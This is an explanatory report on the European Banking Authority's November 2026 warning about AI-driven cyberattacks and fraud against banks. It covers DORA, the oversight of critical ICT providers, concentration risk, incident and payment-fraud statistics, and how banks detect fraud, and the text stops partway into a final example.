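# The European Banking Authority's November 2026 warning on AI, cyberattacks and bank fraud

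## The November 2026 warning and what is needed to understand it

On 19 November 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common banking rules and monitors risks across banks, warned that artificial intelligence (AI) raises the risk of cyberattacks and fraud against banks. The warning appeared in its Autumn 2026 Risk Assessment Report, part of a twice-yearly series on the condition of banks and the risks they face in the EU and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The EBA also said that a disruption could spread to many banks because they depend on the main technology providers, according to the Agence France-Presse story that ran in La Nación as *Organismo europeo alerta sobre riesgos de la inteligencia artificial para los bancos*. The EBA judged the banks resilient overall and noted that they already use AI to find weaknesses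 in their own systems.

News agencies led with AI, but the EBA titled its press release *EU/EEA banks continue to display resilience amid sovereign debt pressures* (2026), and its summary put "evolving operational threats" last among four concerns, after geopolitics, government debt and the links between financial firms. The warning is compatible with the EBA's view that banks are resilient, because that view rests on their capital, liquidity and profits. Capital, roughly the owners' money in the bank, absorbs losses but does not restore a payment system after an attack, so a very well-capitalised bank can still leave its customers unable to pay for groceries.

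### Six terms

- Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems or from outside events, including cyberattacks and fraud. A crashed payment system causes an operational loss; a borrower who cannot repay causes a credit loss.
- ICT (information and communication technology) is the software, hardware, networks and data services a bank runs on, from its mobile app to the rented cloud servers that hold its customer records.
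- A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to break in or cause harm, such as an online-banking login page that lets a visitor skip the password check.
- A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. A bank with a faulty login page would first test the patch, to make sure that it does not lock out real customers, and then install it.
- Generative AI is AI that produces text, images, speech, video or code. A bank can use it to draft replies to customers, and a fraudster can use it to imitate a finance director's voice on the telephone.
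- A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. A bank's security team might set one to read the code of its payment software and look for vulnerabilities.

### Who does what

The EBA's main work is on rules and comparison. It drafts common rules for banks, tries to get supervisors in different countries to apply them alike, and collects data on the whole sector. It does not supervise most banks day to day. (It does have a few direct powers, among them a share in the oversight of large technology providers.)

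The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest euro-area banks day to day. These "significant" banks mostly have more than €30 billion in assets. In its annual supervisory review (SREP), the ECB scores each bank's risks and sets requirements. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported the latest results one day after the EBA's warning. The ECB can also approach banks between reviews, as it did in July 2026, when it asked large European banks to prepare for AI cyber threats (Euronews, *La BCE demande aux banques de se préparer aux cybermenaces de l’IA*, 2026).

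As a central bank, the ECB publishes its own survey of dangers to the financial system, the *Financial Stability Review* (2026). The November 2026 edition contains a warning much like the EBA's, about cyber threats and heavy reliance on a small group of providers. This warning is an opinion, but the ECB is also a supervisor and can give a bank orders through the annual review.

National authorities such as Germany's BaFin supervise the smaller euro-area banks, under the ECB's general oversight. In EU countries outside the euro, authorities such as Sweden's Finansinspektionen supervise the banks. These national authorities matter to the AI question because the EBA thinks smaller banks may be especially vulnerable to the newest AI models.

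The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the financial system as a whole, including insurers, funds and markets, but does not supervise any bank. It can issue warnings and recommendations, mostly to governments and authorities, and those who receive a recommendation must act on it or explain why they have not. Christine Lagarde chairs the ESRB and also heads the ECB. In a speech covered in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), she argued that AI is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions. A hundred banks may each have good reasons to choose the same cloud company, and a supervisor who looks at only one of them will find nothing wrong. But the banks then share a point of failure, which someone can notice only by looking at all of them together. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That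 AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) describes the ESRB's July 2026 report on the risks that frontier models pose to finance.

### What the warning obliges a bank to do

The warning does not directly oblige banks to do anything. The EBA publishes these reports under Article 32 of its founding regulation. Its page *Risk reports and other thematic work* explains that this article gives it the task of monitoring market developments and informing other EU bodies and the general public. For example, eight days after the June 2026 edition came out, the EBA's chair, François-Louis Michaud, sent the report to the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states meet, with a note headed *Banking Prudential* (2026).

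The wording of the June edition, the EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026), reflects this limit. The EBA wrote that banks "should" take a risk-sensitive approach to AI and regularly run penetration tests (staged break-ins) on their AI systems. It used mandatory language only for the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU law that has governed ICT risk in finance since January 2025, because DORA already binds banks. The report itself is not binding, but a bank that leaves a serious vulnerability open for months may well be in breach of DORA.

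The report can still cost a bank money indirectly. The heads of the national supervisory authorities sit on the EBA's Board of Supervisors, which commented on the June text, so the people who examine banks know its contents and contributed to them. A supervisor who shares the concern can raise it in a bank's annual review, lower the bank's score, or require it to fix problems or hold more capital. The EBA can also issue guidelines, which national authorities must follow or explain why they do not, and draft technical standards, which bind banks once the European Commission adopts them. Each of these steps is a separate decision with its own procedure, and none follows automatically from a warning.

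### Measured losses and surveyed opinion

The EBA draws on two main kinds of data, and they do not always point the same way.

The EBA uses supervisory returns, the forms that banks must file with their supervisors, who pass them on to the EBA every quarter. For the June edition, these covered 161 banks in 30 countries, with more than 80% of the sector's assets. They record figures such as how many operational loss events a bank had and how many euros it lost. The EBA also asks banks about their plans, expectations and worries in its Risk Assessment Questionnaire, which 85 banks answered in spring 2026. *Risk Assessment Questionnaire (RAQ)* (2026) states that the EBA publishes the answers only in aggregate, so an outsider cannot tell which bank gave which answer. The EBA's other sources are market intelligence, informal conversations with the industry and, since 2025, the incident reports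 that financial firms file under DORA.

The June figures show how far the two can diverge. In the questionnaire, 74% of banks named cyber risk and data security as a main driver of operational risk, more than named any other driver. In the supervisory returns, ICT events accounted for about €0.73 billion of banks' €15.2 billion in operational losses in 2025, or roughly 5%. The categories do not match exactly (a theft by hackers might count as fraud in one place and as a cyber event in another), but labelling alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. More plausibly, the banks were answering a question about what might happen, while the returns record what did. Losses from cyber risk tend to be small in most years but could be ruinous in a single year.

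The figures on measured losses also need careful reading. The number of newly reported ICT loss events fell from about 46,000 in 2024 to about 26,000 in 2025, while losses rose from €0.65 billion to €0.73 billion. The average loss therefore rose from about €14,000 to about €28,000, though these averages are rough because the totals include corrections to losses from earlier years. The same data could be cited to argue that ICT risk was falling or rising, depending on whether one used the count or the average. Across operational risk as a whole, the number of events rose by 25% while losses fell by 5%.

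Each bank in the survey could name up to three drivers of operational risk. The share that named cyber risk fell to 74% from 82% a year earlier, which the EBA suggested might indicate better management of technology risks. But with only three choices, a bank could also have dropped cyber risk because another concern had become more pressing, even if it felt no safer from cyberattacks.

Besides giving opinions, banks answer factual questions in the questionnaire, such as whether they have suffered a cyberattack that caused, or could have caused, a major ICT incident. In the spring round, 56% said they had not, up from 42% a year earlier. The EBA labels this result "first half of 2026", but the banks replied in February and March, so their answers cannot cover the whole half-year. They also replied before April, when CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, cautioned that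 advanced AI models were changing the economics of finding vulnerabilities.

This timing affects how to read any EBA statement about frontier models. In June the EBA wrote, within a few lines, that such models were at the very least increasing cyber risk further and that its data showed no material increase in cyberattacks. The two statements are consistent because the data covered past attacks, while the statement about models was a judgement about what they make possible. That judgement therefore rested much more on what was known about the models than on banks' losses so far.

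### Three meanings of "AI raises the risk"

An authority that says AI raises the risk to banks may mean any of three things, and the EBA tends to group them together. Its June list of risks from the use of AI tools includes operational failures, bias, enhanced cyberattacks and reliance on third-party providers in a single sentence, although these risks have different causes and need different remedies.

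Attackers use AI, which can help them exploit software flaws or deceive people. To break into a bank's software, a criminal has to find a vulnerability, write code that exploits it and use that code before the bank installs a patch. Frontier models can speed up the first two steps, but the bank's response does not automatically speed up to match. The bank must learn of the flaw, obtain a patch, test it and install it on systems that customers are using. A criminal can instead use a convincing message or a cloned voice to trick a person into handing over a password or approving a payment. The EBA reported in June that attackers increasingly use AI to amplify this sort of deception. Neither method requires the bank to use AI, so a bank that banned every AI tool would face the same attackers and lose a means of finding its own flaws before they do.

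Banks' own AI systems can fail without an attacker, or someone can abuse them. A model that scores loan applications may have learned from poor data and turn down people who would have repaid. A trading model may sell into a falling market and make the fall worse. A customer might abuse a bank's chat assistant by wording a question so that it reveals another customer's details. Banks can largely address these risks themselves by deciding which tasks to give to AI, testing each system before and after launch, and making a named person answerable for it.

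Few banks can build a frontier model, so most will depend on AI companies for access to one, usually on rented cloud servers. If the supplier has an outage, raises its prices, withdraws a model or falls under a foreign government's restrictions, the bank has a problem even though nobody attacked it and its own systems worked as designed, and the supplier's other customers have the same problem on the same day. In the June edition, about 80% of banks pointed to ICT providers when the EBA asked about their dependence on companies outside the EU and the European Economic Area. That figure covers ICT suppliers of every kind, as does the passage on providers that Agence France-Presse quoted from the November report. AI companies are a growing part of this dependence, but banks relied on a handful of technology firms long before they rented any AI models, so AI explains only part of the concern.

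A single incident can involve all three. Suppose several banks run their customer assistants on one supplier's model, and a criminal uses a different model to find a vulnerability in that supplier's software. The criminal breaks in and alters the assistants so that they ask customers for their passwords. The supplier might have prevented this by patching faster. Each bank would have been better protected if it had set tighter limits on what its assistant could ask for. Fewer banks would have been affected if they had used a wider range of suppliers, but no single bank controls how many others use the same one.

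## From January 2025: Banks' technology providers come under EU oversight

A bank can share a supplier with its competitors in several ways, and it cannot see all of them. Large cloud companies group their data centres into regions, and if several banks rent servers in one region, a power or network fault there can stop them all. Banks can also share payment software while running it in different buildings, and a faulty update then affects every bank that installs it. Shared security tools are a particular danger because software that detects intruders needs deep access to each computer and has to update itself often. One bad update can crash machines at many companies before anyone has had time to test it.

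Subcontractors are harder to spot. A bank might buy its mobile app and its fraud checks from different firms and think it has spread its risk, even though both firms rent servers from the same cloud company. The bank has no contract with that company and may learn of the overlap only when the app and the fraud checks fail at the same time.

### The TARGET outage of 27 February 2025

On 27 February 2025, six weeks after DORA took effect, two systems shared by banks across the euro area failed. T2, through which banks send each other large payments, stopped for about ten hours, and T2S, through which they settle securities trades, stopped for about eight. The Eurosystem (the ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries) runs both. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), a core component of the storage system had malfunctioned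 in a way that nobody had seen in similar systems. The Eurosystem switched to its second site and checked that the data were intact before reopening the systems. Some salaries and pensions arrived late.

The banks lost most of a day in the outage because they all depended on the same system, even though the operator had a backup site. The outage involved neither an attacker nor a foreign technology company.

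Two months later a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. The major banks kept their data centres running on generators, but many customers lost the internet connections they needed to reach their banks, and shops' card terminals ran out of battery or lost their signal.

### Ten banks, one provider

Supervisors worry about banks sharing a provider, even one no worse than any other, partly because sharing makes it more likely that many banks will fail at once. Suppose ten banks are each down on 1% of days. If each bank has its own provider and the providers fail independently, the chance that all ten are down on the same day is 0.01 to the tenth power, or 10⁻²⁰. If all ten use one provider, the chance is 1%.

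| | Ten independent providers | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks down per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Days a year with at least one bank down | about 35 | about 4 |
| Chance that all ten are down on a given day | 10⁻²⁰ | 1% |

In both cases, the ten banks together lose an average of about 36 bank-days a year. With separate providers, the outages are spread over some 35 days and nearly always affect one bank at a time, so a customer whose card fails can often use another bank's card or borrow from a friend. With one provider, all ten banks go down together on three or four days a year, and nobody's card works.

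10⁻²⁰ is far too low for real banks, because no ten providers are fully independent. They use the same power grid and much of the same software, and a blackout like the Iberian one can hit them all. But the gap between the two cases is so large that the point holds even if the providers have a good deal of hidden dependence on each other or on shared systems.

### What DORA requires of a bank

DORA has applied since 17 January 2025. It aims to ensure that financial firms can "withstand, respond to and recover from" any ICT disruption, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. Most of the regulation concerns what the firms themselves must do.

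The bank's board is responsible for ICT risk. The bank has to identify its most important functions and the systems that support them, protect those systems, watch for faults and intruders, keep backups, and have a plan for restoring service. It keeps all of these duties when it rents servers from a cloud company. If a cloud failure takes down the bank's app, the bank still has to answer to its supervisor for how well it prepared.

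A bank must also keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services. For important functions, the register must include subcontractors, so the bank has to ask its fraud-check provider whose servers the provider uses. Supervisors can combine thousands of registers to find dependencies that a single bank's register wouldn't reveal, for example that a little-known software company supports payments at half the banks in a country.

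When something does go wrong, the bank decides whether the incident is "major" by applying set thresholds, such as how long the service was down and how many clients it affected. For a major incident it sends its supervisor three reports:

- a first notice within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after learning of it
- a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice
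- a final report, with the cause, within a month of the second report

The supervisor passes the details to the EU authorities and the ECB, which can alert other countries. A bank in Lisbon may then hear from its supervisor about a failing supplier before its own systems show any problems.

All banks must test their important systems. The authorities also select some banks, mainly larger ones, to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. Specialists study how real criminal groups attack banks, then imitate those attacks on the bank's live systems, including parts that a supplier runs. An ordinary scan looks for known flaws, whereas a threat-led test might begin with a false email to an employee and end with the testers able to send payments.

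Finally, the bank needs an exit plan for every supplier that supports an important function. For the mobile app, it needs to know where else the app could run, how to move the customer data and how long the move would take. If the move would take eighteen months, the plan will help when a contract ends but will be of almost no help during an outage.

National authorities can fine banks that break these rules, and the maximum fine varies by country. In a comparison of selected countries, DLA Piper (2025) found limits ranging from 5% of annual turnover in Spain to 10% in Sweden, and fixed limits from €2 million in the Czech Republic to €20 million in Italy. DORA covers only ICT suppliers. The EBA published new guidelines for other services in September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) links them to the sector's growing reliance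 on a small number of suppliers.

### How the authorities choose and oversee critical providers

Before DORA, EU financial supervisors had to deal with cloud companies mostly through the banks that used them. DORA lets supervisors deal directly with a provider once they have designated it as critical. Three EU agencies, together known as the European Supervisory Authorities, share the work: the EBA for banks, EIOPA for insurers and pension funds, and ESMA for securities markets.

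ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities chose the first providers. They collected the registers financial firms keep. They and the national supervisors then assessed how much damage a provider's failure would do, whether the provider supported important functions, and how easily its customers could replace it. Providers they judged critical could object before the final decision. A provider can also volunteer for designation.

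One of the three agencies serves as lead overseer for each critical provider. Under Article 31, *Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022), this is the agency whose firms hold the largest share of assets among the provider's financial customers. If banks hold most of those assets, the EBA leads. Staff from national supervisors join the lead overseer's examination teams, and the providers pay for the oversight through fees.

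The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lets the lead overseer demand a provider's contracts, audit reports and incident reports, summon its representatives to explain them, and enter and seal its business premises. The overseer can then recommend changes, for instance to how the provider rolls out patches, to contract terms that create a single point of failure, or to a planned subcontract with a firm outside the EU.

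The overseer's power to make a provider change is much weaker. The provider has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it will not. If it stays silent or gives a poor explanation, the overseer publishes the provider's name. The overseer can fine a provider only for obstruction, such as withholding documents, refusing an inspection or failing to report what it has done about a recommendation, and not for openly declining to follow one.

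The fines can reach 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of obstruction, for up to six months. A company with €100 billion in yearly turnover takes in about €274 million a day, so it could owe up to €2.7 million a day and about €500 million over six months, or 0.5% of its yearly turnover.

As a last resort, a national supervisor (or the ECB, for a significant bank) can order a bank to suspend its use of the provider's service or end the contract. The supervisor must first consider whether the order would disrupt the bank, and allow time for the bank's exit plan to work. This threat is credible against a small supplier with several rivals. It is less credible against a cloud company that hosts the core systems of a hundred banks, because the company's managers will know that the order could cause the disruption DORA exists to prevent.

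The overseers have even less power outside the EU. Banks can keep using a designated provider from outside the EU only if it has an EU subsidiary within a year. But to inspect premises abroad, the overseer needs the provider's consent and must notify the foreign authority, which can object. If either refuses, the overseer has to rely on the documents it can get. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts of this kind about American cloud companies soon after the first designations. The three agencies did sign a cooperation agreement with British regulators in January 2026.

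### The nineteen designations

On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities published their *List of designated CTPPs* (critical third-party providers). The nineteen companies on it fall roughly into these groups, though several would fit in more than one.

| Main business | Designated companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle |
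| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecoms and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Business software | SAP |
| Financial data and technology | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |

Ten of the nineteen belong to American groups. For some, the agencies named a European subsidiary, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations, and for others the parent, such as Bloomberg L.P. The list is sensibly broad, because failures can spread through shared suppliers. A bank that uses two cloud companies may reach both through one telecoms operator, or both may rent space in the same Equinix building. But no company on the list mainly sells security software, although such software is among the quickest ways for one fault to reach many banks.

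No specialist AI developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is on the list either, although the overseers already cover part of the AI market because Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply AI models to businesses. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work, indicated that AI companies had shown interest in joining. They might well benefit, since a designated supplier can tell cautious banks that EU authorities examine it. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reported that regulators had indicated this. The regulators announced no designation and gave no timetable.

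### The first year of incident reports

In June 2026 the three agencies published their first annual count of major incidents under DORA. Financial firms had reported 3,383 for 2025, or 0.18 per firm covered by the law. More than 60% came from banks, at 0.57 per bank, and another 16% from payment firms. The agencies warned against concluding that banks are the weakest part of the sector, since banks and payment firms had been reporting incidents under an older law since 2018 and were used to doing it.

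Each firm that suffers a major incident files its own report, even when several firms are affected by the same cause. One failure at a company that runs the core systems of thirty savings banks can therefore add thirty incidents to the total. The total measures how often firms were hit, and the number of separate failures must be lower. The agencies also left out about 15% of the incidents that firms had notified, because no final report had arrived by 5 February 2026. If complicated incidents take longer to close, the remaining sample leans towards simple ones.

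Firms traced 29% of major incidents to a failure at a third party. This is the best available measure of how much disruption suppliers cause in the sector, but the European Supervisory Authorities counted other financial firms and infrastructure operators as third parties, as well as technology companies. They gave no separate figure for the nineteen critical providers, but they plan to match incident reports against the contract registers, which should make one possible.

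About a third of the incidents (1,056) affected more than one country. Around a third of these reached only one or two member states, but about 8% of all incidents, roughly 270, affected more than ten countries. More than two-thirds of this last group involved a failed system or process.

Most incidents did little harm. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, and only 30 affected more than a million transactions. The agencies wrote that two-thirds of incidents affected few or no transactions, but the shares they gave (32% with none and 26% with fewer than 1,000) add up to 58%. The cost figures are even less reliable. About half the reports listed a cost of zero or under €1,000, and the agencies suspect that firms left out staff time they should have counted.

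Cyber incidents made up 10% of the total. A third of the attacks were attempts to flood a website with traffic until it stopped responding. The agencies took the low share as a sign that defences were working, but it could also mean that attackers had not tried very hard or that some intrusions had gone unnoticed. The agencies added in ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026) that firms would need the highest standards of security to keep pace with highly capable AI tools. The 2025 figures contain no evidence of this, because firms did not have to report whether an attacker had used AI.

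As with banks' cyber losses, one mostly quiet year is a poor guide to how bad the worst year could be. If a shared provider failed completely once in twenty years, data from most single years would not include the failure.

### Are banks safer with a few large providers?

There is a good case that large cloud companies are more reliable than banks' own systems. A large cloud company can hire security specialists whom a regional bank could not attract, keep copies of data at several sites, and install a patch once for thousands of customers. A bank that runs its own servers has to do all this with a small team, often on old equipment. If large providers fail less often, moving to them reduces the average number of outages, and a rule that pushed banks back to running their own servers could leave the banks' customers worse off.

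The incident reports only slightly support this view. About 70% of major incidents did not originate with a third party, but that proves little without knowing how much of the sector's technology third parties run. If they run 29% of it, their systems fail at the same rate as the firms' own.

The main reply is that sharing a provider can improve reliability but also increases concentration, which can cancel the benefit. If the ten banks shared a provider ten times as reliable as their separate ones, it would be down on 0.1% of days. The average number of banks down each day would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, but all ten would go down together about once every three years, which would practically never happen with independent providers.

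Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to lose ten banks at once than to lose them on ten different days. If it is no worse, the shared provider causes a tenth of the expected harm. If harm instead grows with the square of the number of banks down, losing ten together does a hundred times the damage of losing one. Expected harm is then nearly equal, at 0.109 units a day with independent providers and 0.1 with the shared one. A shared provider that was only five times as reliable would be clearly worse. Much of the disagreement over concentration is about the size of the reliability advantage and the extra harm from simultaneous failure, and neither can yet be determined from the DORA data.

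Large providers may also be less careful than their resources allow. In December 2026, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies. How quickly a provider patches affects the security of all its customers at once.

Reliance on companies outside the EU adds a risk that good engineering cannot remove. A cloud company can copy a bank's data to three countries and survive a fire in any of them, but if its home government orders it to stop serving European banks, the bank loses access to every copy at once. The likelihood of such an order is a political judgement, and reasonable people disagree about it. The three agencies named external dependencies as a key vulnerability in the European Banking Authority's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies, cyber threats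 and private credit* (2026), and the EBA discussed providers again in its November report.

The ECB advises financial firms to map their dependence on cloud and AI suppliers and prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*. A working fallback is expensive because the bank has to keep its software running, or nearly ready to run, on two different systems. A fallback also helps less if every bank picks the same second provider.

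Spreading the banks across providers would achieve much of the same effect, even if no bank had a fallback. If five of the ten banks used one provider and five used another, each down independently on 1% of days, all ten would fail together on 0.01% of days, or about once in 27 years. Yet each bank would still be down on 1% of days, so none has a reason of its own to pay for the move. DORA requires each bank to consider how far it depends on a single supplier, and it lets overseers recommend contract terms that avoid single points of failure. But it does not let anyone decide how many banks may use the same provider.

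## Payment fraud in 2025 and what generative AI adds to it

Payment fraud can succeed while every system at a bank and its suppliers is working normally, because the criminal needs only one payment to go through.

In unauthorised fraud, the criminal gives the payment order, for instance by buying a laptop with a stolen card number or emptying a customer's online account. In payer manipulation, a criminal tricks the customer into giving the order. For example, a retired teacher moves her savings to a "safe account" after a call from someone posing as her bank, or a company pays a builder's invoice on which a criminal has changed the account number. Payment fraud figures cover customers' payments and exclude thefts of a bank's own money, such as the one at Crédit Mutuel Arkéa in November 2026.

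Banks' main defence is strong customer authentication, which EU law has required for most electronic payments since 2020. The customer must give two independent proofs of identity from different categories: something they know (a PIN), something they have (a phone) or something they are (a fingerprint). A thief with only a card number has neither the PIN nor the phone, so the payment fails. The retired teacher passes the check because she types her PIN into her own phone, and the amount on the screen doesn't alert her because it is the one the caller told her to expect.

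In a summary of its joint report with the ECB, the EBA (2025) wrote that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong authentication. Authentication may explain part of that gap by shifting fraud elsewhere, since thieves with stolen card numbers look for sellers who do not ask for a second proof of identity. The EBA found the benefit of strong authentication less clear for credit transfers (payments sent from one account to another).

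Some criminals get past authentication without the customer's help, though deceiving the customer is usually much less work. INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) describes a South American gang that forged fingerprints with laser equipment and took over victims' phone numbers to intercept their security codes.

### The European figures

The latest joint figures from the EBA and the ECB run to the end of 2024. Fraud across the European Economic Area totalled €4.2 billion that year, up from €3.5 billion in 2023 and €3.4 billion in 2022. That was about 0.002% of the value of all payments, or two cents in every €1,000. The EBA called the rate stable, but because of rounding, it could rise from 0.0016% to 0.0024% and still be reported as 0.002%.

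NoCash's *The future of fraud fighting* (2026) reports a rate of 0.001% for credit transfers alone. The other payment types together must therefore have had a higher rate. The low rate for transfers is a poor measure of the risk to households, because the total includes very large payments between companies.

| 2024 | Credit transfers | Card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fraudulent payments | €2.5 billion, up 24% | €1.3 billion, up 4% |
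| Losses | €2.2 billion, up 16% | €1.33 billion, up 29% |
| Who usually gave the order | the deceived customer | the criminal |

A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* gives the growth in the value of fraud, and the loss figures come from the EBA. The value of fraud includes every payment that banks identified as fraudulent, while losses are what somebody ended up paying. For cards, the two grew at such different rates that a change in how firms recorded or recovered losses seems a more likely explanation than a surge in crime.

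Payer manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024, a share that had risen sharply in a year, according to Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025). In card fraud, the criminal usually initiated the payment using stolen details, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

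This difference largely explains who pays. Under current EU law, a bank must normally refund a payment its customer did not authorise, but a customer who approved a payment usually bears the loss. Customers bore about 85% of losses on transfers in 2024, or nearly €1.9 billion.

Ireland's central bank counted €179 million of fraudulent payments in 2025, 27% more than in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). Customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in losses, or about three-quarters. In Cyprus, customers have on average borne about 95% of losses on transfers, and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) put payer manipulation at 70% of transfer fraud cases. Austria's central bank, the OeNB (2026), recorded €115.4 million of fraud in 2025. Its provisional figure for the first half of 2026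 was €50.8 million, 12% more than a year earlier but 27% less than in the preceding six months.

None of these figures shows how much AI contributed, because banks report who gave the payment order but do not have to report what tools the criminal used.

### How generative AI helps a fraudster

Most of the frauds that police now link to AI are old ones. An investment scam or a false romance may need weeks of conversation with the victim. According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, a fraud network used to need a trained person who could hold that conversation in the victim's language, which limited how many people it could target at once. A language model can write fluent Finnish or Greek for a criminal who speaks neither, and can keep many conversations going. Customers can therefore no longer rely on spelling mistakes as a warning sign.

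Criminals can also copy a voice, such as a finance director's, to get a payment approved. INTERPOL reported that ten seconds of audio, perhaps from a social media post, is enough for a convincing clone. Criminals can also use voice clones for unauthorised fraud. Some victims told the City of London Police (2026), the lead force for fraud in the UK, that they believed criminals had used cloned voices to get past telephone banking security checks. A good clone can pass such a check if the bank treats the customer's voice as proof of identity.

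Fraudsters can use a forged invoice to persuade a company to pay, and a forged passport with a matching AI-generated face to open the account that receives the money. INTERPOL's member countries have reported more of these invented identities, which mix real and AI-generated details.

The fall in cost may matter more than the gain in realism. Suppose that one target in 1,000 ends up paying, and that working on each target takes €8 of a criminal's staff time. The scam breaks even only if the average victim loses €8,000. If software cuts the cost to €1 per target, the break-even loss falls to €1,000, and many people who were not worth the trouble become worth contacting. This happens even if the messages are no more convincing than before. (The criminal still needs bank accounts to receive the money and people to launder it, and AI has probably made those cheaper by much less.)

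### Counting AI-linked cases

One of the few official counts of AI-related fraud comes from the City of London Police and covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Reports in which the victim identified AI as a factor rose from 193 in 2024/25 to 956 in 2025/26, and reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud made up the largest share. Victims had typically seen an AI-generated video of a celebrity or other public figure seeming to recommend an investment.

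These sums are a small share of total fraud losses. The national reporting service, Report Fraud (2026), put reported fraud losses for 2024/25 at £2.6 billion, and even the later year's AI-linked losses equal less than 0.4% of that. Investment fraud alone produced 34,673 reports in 2025, according to City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), so AI-linked reports would make up less than 3% of these even if all 956 concerned investment fraud.

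The true share is probably much higher, because the label depends on what the victim noticed, and the best fakes are the least likely to be noticed. One man invested after watching a video of a celebrity's endorsement and learned that it was probably fake only when he later came across warnings. Without them, he might have reported an ordinary investment fraud. AI use is even harder to detect in a well-written email.

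The growth rate is also doubtful because people heard far more about deepfakes in 2025/26 than a year earlier. Some victims will have suspected AI in cases they would previously have described differently, and some of them will have been wrong. The UK also replaced its reporting service, Action Fraud, in December 2025, partway through 2025/26, and a new service can change what victims report. The use of AI may therefore have risen by much less than the fivefold rise in reports, or by more.

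INTERPOL's assessment contains the most widely repeated figure, an estimate that AI-enabled fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud. INTERPOL (2026) stated the figure as fact in its press release, without a source. A footnote in the assessment cites Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments.

Jacqueline Burns Koven, who heads cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, told a US Senate committee how the company had compared cryptocurrency scams that had visibly paid Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software, with scams that had no such payments on record (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). Scams linked to an AI seller took in $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for the others, and received about nine times as many transfers a day.

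This method avoids relying on victims' guesses, but it does not support the claim that INTERPOL drew from it. The figures measure revenue, not profit, which also depends on costs. They cover only cryptocurrency scams, and the comparison group includes scammers who use AI, because many buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, as Burns Koven acknowledged. Most importantly, large criminal networks buy more of everything. In the same testimony, scams that bought phishing kits (ready-made false websites and messages) took in 688 times as much as regular scams. A kit is unlikely to multiply a given gang's takings by that much. More likely, the buyers are serious gangs rather than amateurs, and the same may be true of AI tools.

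INTERPOL also wrote that AI agents can now plan and carry out whole fraud schemes. The steps it listed include breaking into systems, choosing valuable data and setting a ransom. These steps describe extortion by hackers, so they give little indication of how often agents trick bank customers into paying.

### How banks look for fraud

An instant transfer in euros must arrive within ten seconds, so a bank has very little time to judge it. Banks therefore use machine learning, often of a kind much older than generative AI. Engineers train a model on past payments that the bank has marked as legitimate or fraudulent. The model learns which combinations of features tended to accompany fraud, such as a new payee, an unusually large amount, a phone the customer has never used or a receiving account opened last week. It then gives every new payment a score, and the bank holds or questions those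 that score above a threshold.

Payer manipulation is harder to spot than unauthorised fraud because the customer makes the payment at home on their own phone. The best clues often concern the receiving account. Burns Koven recommended that banks check payments against likely scam accounts and not rely only on signs in the customer's behaviour. Even a correct alert may not stop the payment, since the criminal may have coached the victim to ignore warnings and lie to the bank about the payment's purpose.

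The rarity of fraud also means that even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 20 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent. (That is 0.002%, like the European rate, although the European rate is a share of value.) A detector that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest payments would catch 18 of the 20 frauds. It would also flag about 1,000 of the 999,980 honest payments, so only 18 of the roughly 1,018 alerts, or 1.8%, would be real.

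This detector is right about 99.9% of all payments, which sounds excellent until one notices that a detector that never flagged anything would be right about 99.998%. For a bank, the useful numbers are how many frauds it catches and how many honest customers it bothers for each one. It can trade one against the other by moving the threshold, as in this invented example:

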